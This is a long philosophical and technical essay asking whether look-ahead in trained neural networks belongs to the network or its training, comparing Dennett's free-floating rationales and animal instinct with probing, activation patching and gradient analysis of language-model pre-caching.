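# Free-Floating Rationales and Trained Look-Ahead: Whose Foresight Is It?

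## The question and what is needed to follow it

Foresight, in a minimal sense, is choosing now because of what one represents as coming later. A person who stocks up on flour in October because they expect snow on the road has foresight. A young squirrel burying nuts in its first autumn behaves similarly, but it has never experienced a winter and need not picture one to dig. There is still a good reason for it to bury the nuts, which is that it will need them in winter.

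Some artificial neural networks raise the same puzzle. Researchers have found information about later moves or words inside networks that play games or write text, and this information affects the network's present choice. An automatic training process shaped this computation, and no programmer wrote it. People disagree about whether the foresight belongs to the trained network, to its training, or to both.

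The evidence that squirrels don't have to learn to hide nuts is fairly clear. Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry in a German school reference work, describes squirrels raised in isolation on powdered food. When they met their first nut, they scraped at the ground, set the nut down, covered it and tamped the soil, as experienced squirrels do. Opening nuts does take some learning. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956), in *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen*, watched 21 captive squirrels learn to open hazelnuts and concluded that turning, gnawing and prising are innate, but that each animal has to learn how to combine them. The tame ones also regularly stole Christmas tree ornaments and hid them in the way typical of the species. Ornaments aren't food, so whatever triggers the hiding is probably not an estimate of next winter's meals.

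Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, compare a squirrel's hoard to the fat that whales store before migrating. The brain researcher Sen Cheng says in a news item from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2016) that a squirrel would hoard even if people had fed it every winter of its life. The behaviour persists because it helped earlier squirrels survive winter. *A future food boom rescues the negative effects of early-life adversity* reports that the first winter is the worst survival bottleneck in the life of a young Yukon red squirrel, which piles spruce cones in a larder and defends it. An animal can then respond to a present cue in place of the future event. For instance, *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* reports that black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days shorten.

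Philosophers asked whose foresight this is long before anyone built a network. Thomas Aquinas held that an animal moves toward the future "as though it foresaw" it, because a divine intellect that does foresee the future gave the animal its instinct. The theologian William Paley argued that the "prospection" must be somewhere, and that it "is not in the animal, but in the Creator". Gary Cziko quotes both in *The Emergence of Instinct*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*. Paley assumes that if the animal does not look ahead, some other mind must. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects that assumption. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he agrees that natural selection includes no foresight. Elsewhere he uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains why a design exists, even if no one ever had that reason in mind.

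### Eighteen counters, four machines

A small game makes the question easier to handle. Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile of eighteen, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is a variant of Nim, an old family of counter-taking games. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) gives language models much the same task, with one pile and a limit on how many counters a player can take per turn.

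The right first move is to take 2. To see why, start from the end. A player who faces 4 counters must leave 3, 2 or 1, and the opponent then takes them all. So leaving 4 wins. Leaving 8 wins as well, because whatever number $k$ the opponent takes, the reply $4-k$ brings the pile down to 4. The same holds for 12 and 16. With $n$ counters on the table, the winning move is therefore the remainder when $n$ is divided by 4:

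$$18 = 4 \times 4 + 2, \quad \text{so take 2 and leave 16.}$$

If the remainder is zero, every move loses against a perfect opponent.

Now let four machines face the 18 counters. All of them take 2.

The table machine has a list with one entry for each pile size. Another program computed the list beforehand by backward induction, solving the smallest piles first and working up. The table machine only reads the entry for 18. Its move is a cached response, a stored answer retrieved without computing the consequences that make it right.

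The rule machine divides 18 by 4 and takes the remainder. Its calculation includes no later positions, although the proof that the rule is correct is entirely about them.

The search machine plays out the possible continuations. A game that begins with 18 counters can be played to the end in 35,890 ways. A plain search goes through all of them (a better one skips most) and finds that taking 2 is the only move that leaves the opponent without a winning reply. This machine performs look-ahead, meaning that when it chooses a move, it computes information about later states or actions, and that information affects the choice.

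The last machine is a trained neural network. Given the number 18, it outputs the move 2, and nobody knows how. It might contain something like the table, the rule or the search, a mix of all three, or a method without a name.

### Training and run time

A neural network consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the network's moves.

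Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. Suppose the network gives a probability to each of the three moves, and the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct one. If the network puts 0.2 on taking 2 from 18 counters, the loss is about 1.61. If it puts 0.9 there, the loss is about 0.11. Gradient descent works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose a little, and then shifts the weight a little the other way:

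$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A computer repeats the step over many positions, often millions of times. The correct moves can come from a list of examples. Alternatively, the network can play games, and the process adjusts the weights to make moves from won games more likely, which amounts to raising a reward.

With either method, the loss or reward depends only on the moves, not on how the network arrives at them. A table, a rule and a search that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, though gradient descent may reach some of them more easily than others. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) stresses that the solution to Nim is easy to compute once someone knows the rule but hard to discover through training. The existence of a simple rule for the counters game is therefore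 poor evidence that a network trained on the game uses that rule.

Then training stops and the weights stay as they are. From here on the network is at run time. Each new position sets off a new pattern of intermediate results, which researchers call the network's activity, while the weights that turn one layer's results into the next remain the same. The training process plays no further part in the choice of a move, much as the squirrel's ancestors play none in the digging. (Some systems go on adjusting their weights in use, which blurs the line.)

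### Whose foresight?

Suppose that the trained network does look ahead when it takes 2. Someone may then credit the network itself with the foresight, because it represents what could follow and chooses accordingly, however it acquired that ability. People owe their brains to evolution and much of their skill to teachers, but we still credit them with foresight when they stock a larder. On this view, the credit depends on the computation the network runs, so a network that merely stored a table would not qualify.

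Those who credit the foresight to the training, or to the people who set it up, argue that the weights have their present values because of how earlier choices turned out. The network carries out the result, as the squirrel carries out its instinct. They can accept that the network computes look-ahead and still hold that the purpose of this computation comes entirely from the process that shaped it. Philosophers call meaning or purpose that a thing has only at second hand "derived intentionality", as when a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up. But gradient descent responds to losses from moves already made, so those who hold this view have to explain in what sense such a process foresees anything.

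One could also credit both training and the network, for different things. Training explains why the network contains a mechanism that looks ahead at all, and the run explains why that mechanism produced 2 at 18 counters and would produce 3 at 19. This loose version is hard to dispute but not very informative, since other things, such as the power supply, also contribute to every move. Anyone who offers it as a real rival must claim that training and the network each supply something that deserves to be called foresight, and specify what each supplies.

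### Why good play does not settle it

All four machines win from 18 counters, so their wins do not show how each one chooses its moves. The same problem arises with actual networks, such as those that *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs for two small games. One is Nim with three piles of up to seven counters, which has 512 positions. The network, an arithmetic rule and an independent backward-induction solver agree on all of them. The other is Wythoff's game, in which a player may also take equal numbers from two piles at once. There too the network never loses from a position that can be won, but it relies on a stored entry for each of the 64 positions. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell that the first network calculates its moves and the second looks them up.

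For any finite set of positions, someone can write a table that matches the search machine move for move. A complete table for chess would be far too large to write, so the serious alternative to look-ahead is a big collection of rules of thumb about the current board.

Language models add a complication because their training data includes writing about the games they play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gave models Nim in disguised wording, with 100 games for each model and version, and most played about as well as before. Most also recognised the game, so they may have recalled the strategy. In one version, however, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 identified Nim in only 75.7% and 71.3% of their written reasoning and still played almost perfectly. The paper takes this as a sign of reasoning at the moment of decision. That reading is fair but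 limited, because a model can recognise a game without naming it, and reasoning at the moment of decision may mean applying an arithmetic rule without searching through continuations.

Researchers who study animal behaviour face the same problem and have set a strict standard. In *The evolution of foresight*, Suddendorf and Corballis ask researchers to rule out chance, innate predispositions, learned responses to cues and general knowledge before they credit an animal with imagining a particular future event. They put most weight on flexibility in new situations, which for the four machines would mean a change in the rules of the game. Researchers can also record every number inside a network and alter any of them, which is much harder to do with the equivalent activity in a squirrel's brain.

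### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activity. For the counters network, they would record its activity on many positions and train the probe to predict, from that activity alone, how many counters the opponent will face next. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the information is present in some form, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe could also do the calculation itself, which is a reason to keep probes simple. The counters game poses a further problem because the next position is the pile size minus its remainder. A probe could therefore predict the next position from the activity of a rule machine that holds those two numbers but never computes the difference.

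An intervention goes further: researchers change the activity partway through a run and see whether the output changes accordingly. With 17 counters, the right move is 1. Researchers could run the network on 17, save the activity of a few units, then run it on 18, where it normally outputs 2, and paste in the saved values. If the output shifts toward 1, those units carried something the move depends on.

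Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this method, known as activation patching, on Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. They studied only its policy network, which takes in one board and gives a probability for every legal move, without the search program that normally runs around it. For each board they made a slightly altered copy, for example by adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on the copy, then pasted the activity for one square at one layer into the run on the original board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the best move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. A fall of 1 takes a move from 50% to about 27%.

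If the altered board differs too much from the original, nearly everything inside the network changes, and the result can't be used to test for look-ahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept alterations that strongly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of the network. The weaker network presumably also has shallow rules of thumb, so these alterations should mostly leave the output of such rules unchanged.

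Methods like these can show what a move depends on, and so help distinguish search from table lookup. But someone who credits the network with the foresight and someone who calls its purposes derived might accept every measurement and still disagree about whose foresight it is, because they differ over whether a mechanism's origin matters to that question.

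## Dennett's idea of reasons that no one had in mind

When a predator comes close, many birds that nest on the ground act as if they had a broken wing. The predator goes after what looks like an easy catch, and the chase leads it away from the chicks. Biologists call this a distraction display and have found it in many species that are not closely related.

Dennett used the broken-wing display in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), a paper about how to describe the minds of animals. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) reproduces the central passages and criticises them. Dennett first wrote out what a bird would have to think if it planned the trick. Its chicks can't defend themselves, so it must distract any predator that is about to find them. A predator that believed it could catch the adult would chase it, and it would believe this if the adult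 seemed unable to fly. So the bird should pretend to have a broken wing. Such a bird would have beliefs about a predator's beliefs and a plan for changing them, which Dennett thought extremely unlikely. He joked that a more realistic bird would feel a sudden urge to do a silly dance and wonder why.

Dennett gives the bird no credit for the reasoning, but he keeps the reasoning as an explanation, because the display evolved through its power to fool predators. He stops short of concluding that the bird doesn't really deceive anybody. On who recognised the display's power, he writes, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

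A free-floating rationale is a reason why a design is good that explains why the design exists or persists, even if no one has ever represented it. A rationale is represented when some agent or mechanism encodes it and uses it to produce the design or behaviour. The short legs of dachshunds have a represented rationale because breeders wanted short legs and chose which dogs to mate accordingly. The broken-wing display would have one too if the bird went through the reasoning above.

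### How a reason can matter without a reasoner

Birds differ in how they react to a predator near the nest, and the young tend to react as their parents do. Birds whose reactions save more chicks leave more descendants, and after enough generations nearly every bird reacts that way.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, sets out the chain of facts that makes the broken-wing display useful. A parent whose chicks survive has more descendants. The chicks are more likely to survive if the parent draws a nearby predator away, which it can do by looking like easy prey. It can look like easy prey by acting as if its wing were broken. These facts about birds and predators would hold even if no one believed them.

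Some invented numbers show where these facts come in. Suppose that 1% of parents perform the display, that they raise 2.1 surviving young on average while the others raise 2.0, and that the young always behave as their parents did. If $p_n$ is the share of displaying birds after $n$ generations, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \left(\frac{2.1}{2.0}\right)^{n}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}$$

The share passes 99% after 189 generations. The formula contains only numbers of birds, with no term for what a predator believes or what a parent is trying to do. But von Bülow's chain of facts explains why 2.1 is larger than 2.0. If the local predators ate only chicks and ignored adult birds, the display would take effort without saving any chicks, and it should not spread.

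A rationale can therefore support predictions about cases that no one has looked at yet. Dennett's example is moths with eye-like spots on their wings. He expects no such spots where the moths are hunted by bats but not by birds, because a visual trick wouldn't work on bats.

Dennett often writes that natural selection "recognizes" or "appreciates" a reason, usually in quotation marks. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he explains that a variant that happens to work leaves more copies, and selection doesn't have to look for reasons for this to happen. All the bad variants may have arisen too, but they left no descendants, so the living world looks like an unbroken series of good ideas.

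Dennett also relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature and selection *for* it. Suppose the displaying birds also happened to have darker feet. Dark feet would spread along with the display without helping to save any chicks. There would be selection of dark feet but not for them, and only the display, which was selected for, would have a free-floating rationale.

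In *The Evolution of Reasons* (2014), Dennett separates two questions people ask with "why". An answer to "how come?" describes a process without mentioning a purpose. For example, the sight of a predator sets off nerves and muscles that the bird inherited from its ancestors. An answer to "what for?" gives the purpose of the behaviour, which is to draw the predator away.

Dennett holds that on the lifeless Earth only the question "how come?" had answers. In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse retells Dennett's account of how that changed. The Earth already had cycles, such as the tides, the seasons and thousands of repeating chemical reactions. Some of the chemical cycles came to run inside membranes that protected them from disturbance. Once some of these enclosed systems persisted and reproduced better than others, there were reasons why their parts were arranged as they were,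 long before any creature could state a reason.

By 2017, when he published *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett had a slogan for this, "competence without comprehension". The Economist's review, *How humans became intelligent*, compares animals with computers, which calculate without understanding arithmetic. Commonweal's reviewer credits Dennett for not treating the purposes he finds in mindless nature as illusory or second-rate.

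### Does the concept add anything?

Some readers suspected Dennett of inventing mysterious entities. He answered that free-floating rationales are no more mysterious than centres of gravity, which asteroids had long before any physicist existed to calculate them.

Benzon is not persuaded. He thinks the world contains a pattern of interaction between parent, chicks, predator and surroundings, and that the rationale is an idea in the mind of a human who has noticed the pattern. In his view, saying that the rationale itself is out there, floating, treats an idea as a thing. Later the same month, in *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"*, he argued more simply that the term is redundant, because once a biologist has found the pattern, talking about a free-floating rationale doesn't help to predict anything more.

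But Benzon also distinguishes predicting a behaviour from explaining it. To explain why a mother bird acts wounded, he writes, we need the costs and benefits of the things the animals could do. Dennett calls those costs and benefits the rationale, so he and Benzon mostly disagree about a name. Benzon is right that a free-floating rationale isn't an extra thing in the world, and it doesn't cause anything.

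The name is still useful because it lets us say that the same reason is represented in one case and not in another. A father who fakes a limp to lead a bear away from his child has the same reason as the bird, but he has it in mind. "Evolutionary costs and benefits" describes the bird well but leaves out what the bird and the father have in common.

### Mother Nature and the three stances

Dennett's talk of Mother Nature comes from his theory that we can predict what something will do in three ways, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we use what we know about causes and effects. From the design stance, we assume that the thing has a purpose and will work as it should. In an example from Millikan's *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, if I know that the object on the ceiling is a smoke alarm, I can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, even if I don't know what is inside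 it.

When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. For example, if a driver sees an obstacle and doesn't want to crash, he will probably brake. The stance can be pointless, though. As von Bülow notes, we could say that an oxygen atom is eager to complete its electron shell, but that adds little to the chemical explanation.

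Dennett takes the intentional stance toward natural selection. Just as people who ask why John declined an invitation assume that he had a reason, biologists who ask why a bird lays four eggs assume that four is better than three or five. They then look for what would make it better, such as the food supply or the energy needed to produce an egg. Dennett considers this the same activity as interpreting a text or an old machine, such as the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient Greek shipwreck. The best evidence that the mechanism modelled the motions of the planets is that it would have modelled them well.

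The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that anyone can make up such stories about animals. Dennett agrees that a plausible story proves nothing, but he replies that such a story implies other claims, and that biologists learn the most when one of these claims turns out to be false and they have to ask what they left out.

Von Bülow accepts the rationales but rejects the idea that Mother Nature has a mind. He asks whether she could ever be wrong. Suppose we say that she selected sharp eyes because she believed they help animals survive. If that belief could be false, we might sometimes need it to explain a result, just as we need a driver's false belief to explain why he pressed the clutch when he meant to brake. Von Bülow argues that Mother Nature is never wrong in the long run. A few sharp-eyed animals may die in freak accidents, but these even out over many animals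 and generations. So we can drop the belief and say that sharp eyes spread because they help animals survive.

Dennett may overstate how reliably useful variants win, since harmful ones can also take over a population, as he mentions. But when that happens, a biologist would attribute it to chance or some hidden side effect, not to a mistaken belief.

Von Bülow proposes a "selection stance" in place of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance assumes only that a process keeps more of whatever does better on some quality, and that the process makes progress over time. He applies it to genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that improve solutions by varying them and keeping the best, and to animals that repeat whatever earned them a reward.

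Dennett admits that we could describe selection without any intentional language, but he thinks the description would be so cumbersome that we would miss the pattern. Millikan quotes this passage and answers "Not quite". She argues that biologists need to say what eyes and wings are for, but can do so without mentioning beliefs or reasoning. She and von Bülow have the stronger argument, and Dennett could concede the point without giving up much, because a free-floating rationale requires only that a reason made the difference to what survived. By the same standard, someone can say that gradient descent shaped a network for a reason without treating gradient descent as a thinker.

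### Selection has only hindsight

Dennett and his critics agree that natural selection can't look ahead. Dennett illustrates this with the French phrase *reculer pour mieux sauter*, "to step back in order to jump better." Suppose an animal's present design scores 5 for reproductive success. A changed version scores 3, but a further change would raise the score to 9. Animals that score 3 leave fewer descendants, so they usually die out before any of them reaches 9, and the population stays at 5.

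For a few generations, a breeder who knows about the 9 can protect the animals that score 3. She accepts something worse now because of what she represents as coming later, which is foresight in the minimal sense.

Dennett defended his view of selection in a 1993 reply to two commentators, Ringen and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. By Dennett's account, Ringen wanted him either to side with the biologists who explain purpose away as the product of a mechanical process or to accept real purposes of the kind Aristotle believed in. A system with real purposes would respond appropriately to new circumstances as a matter of principle. Dennett answers that there are no such systems, human or otherwise, only better and worse approximations, much as there are no frictionless bearings.

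Selection approximates the ideal rather poorly. It acts as a filter, so a suitable variant will spread if one turns up, but nothing ensures that one will. Ringen had discussed snails castrated by a parasite and said that optimality principles predict the best response will emerge. Dennett replies that it may or may not emerge. If it doesn't, the parasites may wipe out their hosts and then die out themselves, or they may go on exploiting the snails indefinitely.

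He then makes a similar point about engineers. Some habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, with no guarantee that it is right. Others are much cleverer, and some have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design. He finds only differences of degree from natural selection to the best engineer. He concludes that hindsight is "the only sort of sight we can ever count on having" and that our adaptive mechanisms, even at their best, lag slightly behind reality.

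This is a fair point about guarantees. An engineer's forecast for a new bridge rests on experience with old ones, and it can be wrong. But the breeder still differs from natural selection in more than degree, because her belief about the 9 affects what she does with the animals that score 3. That belief may come from past experience and may even be false, but nothing in natural selection could play the same role.

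### The hidden bioengineers

In the same 1990 paper, Dennett asks whether anyone could tell from a finished organism which kind of process had produced it. He imagines a world in which far-sighted engineers have long helped evolution along. Like car engineers, they worked out reasons for their designs and acted on those reasons, but then they hid their traces as well as they could. He doubts that biologists in that world could tell the engineers' work from the results of natural selection.

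The engineers might leave a signature. Dennett mentions a Houston company, NovaGene, that writes its name into unused stretches of its products' DNA. Each amino acid has a letter, and the closest spelling these letters allow is NQVAGENE. But engineers who wanted to stay hidden would leave out the signature.

A better clue would be a design like the 9 above, which selection could not reach by small improvements. Even that would not be conclusive, because a large lucky mutation might have produced it in one step. Dennett sees no clear point at which an accident becomes too improbable to accept.

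He then imagines sending a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah to biologists on Mars, who have to say which ones breeders have altered. They might identify the hen because she neglects her eggs, and the Pekingese because it is so bad at looking after itself. But they might take the barn swallow for a pet because it likes to nest on things that carpenters have built. The features that convinced them the cheetah was wild might also appear in a greyhound, where breeders had patiently encouraged them. Every biologist Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks.

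Dennett concludes that the features of a design may not show whether anyone had its rationale in mind while the design was taking shape. We can still work out the rationale. A Martian could tell that the cheetah's build is good for running without knowing whether anyone had bred it to run.

The same holds for the table machine in the counters game. The program that compiled its list of moves worked backwards, so it represented the later positions. Someone could also fill thousands of tables with random moves, have them play one another, and copy the winners with small random changes. After enough rounds, one of these tables could match the original entry for entry, although nothing in the process had represented a later position. In both tables, the reason for taking 2 from 18 is that it leaves the opponent with 16, a losing pile. Inspecting the tables would not show which one came from the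 program.

So a researcher who looks inside a network and finds look-ahead has not learned whether anyone intended it to be there. But the thought experiment doesn't show that looking inside is pointless, because Dennett's conclusion is about what someone represented while the design was taking shape, and a design can also represent reasons while it operates. Whether the bird thinks through its deception or merely feels an urge depends on what happens in its brain at that moment. The search machine and the table machine differ in a similar way, and interventions can help researchers tell them apart.

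Networks also differ from animals in that their developers can save the training data, the program and copies of the weights from every stage, whereas nobody recorded how the distraction display evolved. The developers may then know much of what Dennett's biologists could not infer. But Dennett holds that even a complete history leaves open what a design is for.

### Is there a fact about what a design is for?

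Dennett builds this argument on ordinary objects. People buy old flat irons as bookends, and an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a boat mooring. The inventor of a device knows what he meant it to do, but he is just one more user, and if others find a better use for it, his intentions are only of historical interest. Dennett makes much the same point about robots, whose design may change in response to their surroundings in ways their designers never foresaw. The designers may then understand a robot's internal states less well than someone who studies what it does now. This applies quite directly to a trained network, since its developers did not write the computation.

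Looking inside may not settle the matter either. Dennett once stood in as an umpire at a baseball game and had to rule on a close play at first base. He jerked his thumb up, which means "out", while shouting "safe". When the players asked what he had meant, he didn't know. Even if a brain scan had found both intentions, each written in the appropriate place, it would only have produced another text to interpret. Dennett concludes that when the evidence runs out, no deeper fact settles what a thing is for or what it means.

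Millikan thinks Dennett confuses what we can know with what is the case. "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history," she writes. If birds left more young because they distracted predators, distracting predators is what the display is for, whether or not anyone can still prove it.

Dennett's doubts about meaning owe much to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that a translator could reassign the meanings of many sentences at once and fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. Millikan replies that the purposes of natural selection can't be reassigned this way, because natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, and so has no connected set of meanings to rearrange.

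She allows for vagueness in particular cases. The size and shape of a peacock's tail are a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. When a frog flicks out its tongue, there may be no principled way to decide whether it is after a fly, food or certain proteins. But doubts about one feature don't apply to all the others.

Millikan also reverses the order of the stances. Dennett starts by interpreting a thing as rational, but Millikan thinks this interpretation works only because of the thing's design. If the ink marks on one corner of a sheet of paper looked like streets you know in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you assumed that someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions by an animal give you grounds to expect more only if something has shaped the animal to act sensibly.

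Her distinction between evidence and fact is sound, but some animals are harder to describe than it suggests. Rouse discusses prairie dogs that dive into their burrows when the shadow of a child's kite passes over. The philosopher Robert Cummins says that such an animal has mistaken the kite for a predator. John Haugeland answers that we could equally well call it skittish and say that it takes a moving shadow as a cue to dive. Prairie dogs that dived survived, whichever description is correct. Similarly, bees that navigate by the sun will accept in its place a green triangle more than thirty times as wide. Even with a complete history, we might not know exactly how to describe what these animals are responding to.

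A network could pose the same problem. The full record of its training on the counters game might show that the look-ahead is there to find winning moves. But it might not show whether a given unit stands for the opponent's next pile or for the present pile minus its remainder, which are the same number in correct play.

### Reading a mind without its history

Dennett also holds that we can't say what an animal believes or wants without assumptions about what evolution shaped it to do, and he extends this to people. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks an animal's behaviour in different surroundings can be enough to tell us what it believes or wants.

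He calls his test the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, we can explain everything it does by one stimulus and one movement, without mentioning what it wants. Another animal might run, swim, climb or kill, depending on which smell or sound it meets. The stimuli have no physical feature in common, and neither do the movements. But in each situation the animal can get food, and its movements usually get it. Because this is what unites them, we have good reason to say that the animal wants food and believes that what it is doing will bring it some.

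Bennett's test has to allow for mistakes, because it means little to say that an animal believes something if it could never be wrong. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes catches a bit of bark that the wind has blown past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have been after any small dark thing, in which case it made no mistake. Dennett would ask what the snapping evolved to do, while Bennett would first look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores bark at other times when it could eat some, it probably wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

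Dennett and Bennett also argued about a vending machine. In Dennett's example, the machine accepts American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same kind. Accepting a quarter was correct in the United States but now counts as a mistake, and Dennett says that only the purposes of the machine's users make it so. Bennett objects that the machine is much too simple to teach us anything about animals. He argues that we can say it never makes mistakes without implying anything about creatures with more complicated behaviour. Dennett replies that he chose a simple machine on purpose, and that those who believe in deeper facts must show what a more complicated system adds.

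Bennett's unity condition looks like an answer to that challenge. Dennett doesn't dispute the details, and says that his own rules for attributing beliefs already cover them. He adds that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. It can be hard to tell which description is right by observing an animal from the outside, but researchers can check whether the same internal activity is at work in all the cases when they study a network.

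Bennett does give history a different role. Suppose that our hungry animal now has to dig for food, which no one has seen it do. Unless its earlier successes in getting food were more than a coincidence, they are no evidence that it will dig. Evolution could explain those successes, because the animal inherited its many ways of getting food from ancestors that survived by getting food. Learning could explain them too, if the animal has found out for itself what works. Bennett therefore thinks that beliefs and desires must be grounded in one or the other, and he finds it odd that Dennett argued with Dretske at such length over which.

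## How gradient descent builds anticipation into a network

Bennett's hungry animal needed a history that made its successes more than a coincidence. A trained network's history is a long series of small weight changes, and researchers can write down what caused each one.

Training can lead a language model to anticipate later text, even though it scores each prediction only on the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Take the sentence "Maria, who grew up in Lisbon, still dreams in Portuguese." The model can predict the comma after "Lisbon" without knowing what people speak there. But training can lead it to look up the language at "Lisbon" anyway, several tokens before it uses the answer to predict "Portuguese."

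### How a later error reaches an earlier computation

Most language models are transformers, which use the same weights at every position in a text. At each position, a transformer builds up a list of numbers, called the hidden state, layer by layer, and then uses it to give a probability to every possible next token. A mechanism called attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier positions, but not later ones. So when the network predicts the word after "dreams in", it can use what it computed at "Lisbon".

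The loss for a text with $n$ positions is a sum:

$$\ell = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n$$

Here $\ell_j$ is $-\ln p$ for the token that really came next at position $j$. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, worked out what gradient descent does with such a sum. They first imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. The loss at position $j$ depends on every copy up to $\theta_j$, because position $j$ reads the earlier hidden states. When all the copies are made equal again, the gradient is

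$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Each term measures how the loss at position $j$ would respond to a change in the weights at position $i$. If we arrange the terms in a grid, those on the diagonal ($i=j$) link a position to its own prediction, while the off-diagonal terms link an earlier computation to a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, though we can't infer from the count how large they are.

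In the simplest case, the later position reads the earlier hidden state $h_i$ directly, and the off-diagonal term is a product:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Suppose $h_i$ is a single number at "Lisbon", and raising it slightly would lower the later loss on "Portuguese" by half as much. Suppose also that raising one weight raises $h_i$ by twice as much. The product of these two effects is $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.01. The next time the network reads a similar sentence, the number at "Lisbon" will be a little higher and "Portuguese" a little more likely.

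### The recorded text already contains the future

The network can't see "Portuguese" while it is processing "Lisbon", but the training process has the whole sentence on file. The computer runs the network over the sentence, compares each prediction with the token that really followed, and works backwards from each error to the computations that contributed to it. By the time the weights change, what lay in the future at "Lisbon" is a matter of record. Training of this sort therefore needs only hindsight, as natural selection does. (Whether it otherwise resembles selection or an animal's own learning is a further question.)

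When the trained network reads "Lisbon", it does whatever lowered the loss on its training texts. It will look up the language even if the new text breaks off at the comma, just as a squirrel still hoards food even if people have fed it every winter.

Training on recorded text also limits how later errors can change the network, because the later tokens stay the same whatever the network predicts now. If the network gives a high probability to "sings" where the text has "dreams", the next words are still "in Portuguese". So this training never rewards a network for choosing a word because of its effect on later words. The off-diagonal terms can only change what the network computes and stores.

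The diagonal terms alone can still teach a network to use guesses about later words in its present prediction. Someone who writes "She ate an" has usually already chosen the noun, so a network that can guess "apple" will be better at predicting "an" rather than "a". Look-ahead improves the immediate prediction here because the writer was thinking ahead.

A network can learn about long stretches of text from a loss that scores one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so minimising the sum of the losses is the same as making the recorded texts as probable as possible.

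*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a stronger result for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Suppose a small checking program reads $k$ tokens at a time and flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin $\alpha$. Cao and Vempala show how to use this program to adjust the model so that its average loss per token falls by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. With a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, that is 0.00025. So if a model has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly do better, no small checker can distinguish its text from real text by more than a small margin.

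The theorem applies to models that minimise the loss, which gradient descent may not find. It also concerns only the text a model produces, so a network could satisfy it with or without look-ahead. Cao and Vempala give an example of something a network can't learn even with full hindsight. A person can pick two large primes, multiply them, and write "The prime factors of" followed by the product and the two primes. The recorded text contains the primes, but to predict them, a network that reads from left to right would have to factor the product, which most researchers assume is infeasible.

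### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A network's hidden state at one position may help with later predictions for either of two reasons. In pre-caching, training has rewarded the network for computing something that helps later predictions but not the present one. Looking up Portuguese at "Lisbon" would be an example. Breadcrumbs are features the network computes for the present prediction that also happen to help later ones. At "Lisbon", the network may encode that the word is a place name, which helps it predict the comma and may also help when the sentence returns to Maria's origins.

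Wu and colleagues separate the two with what they call myopic training, in which the computer leaves out the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer change how the network computes those states. The aim is to find weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

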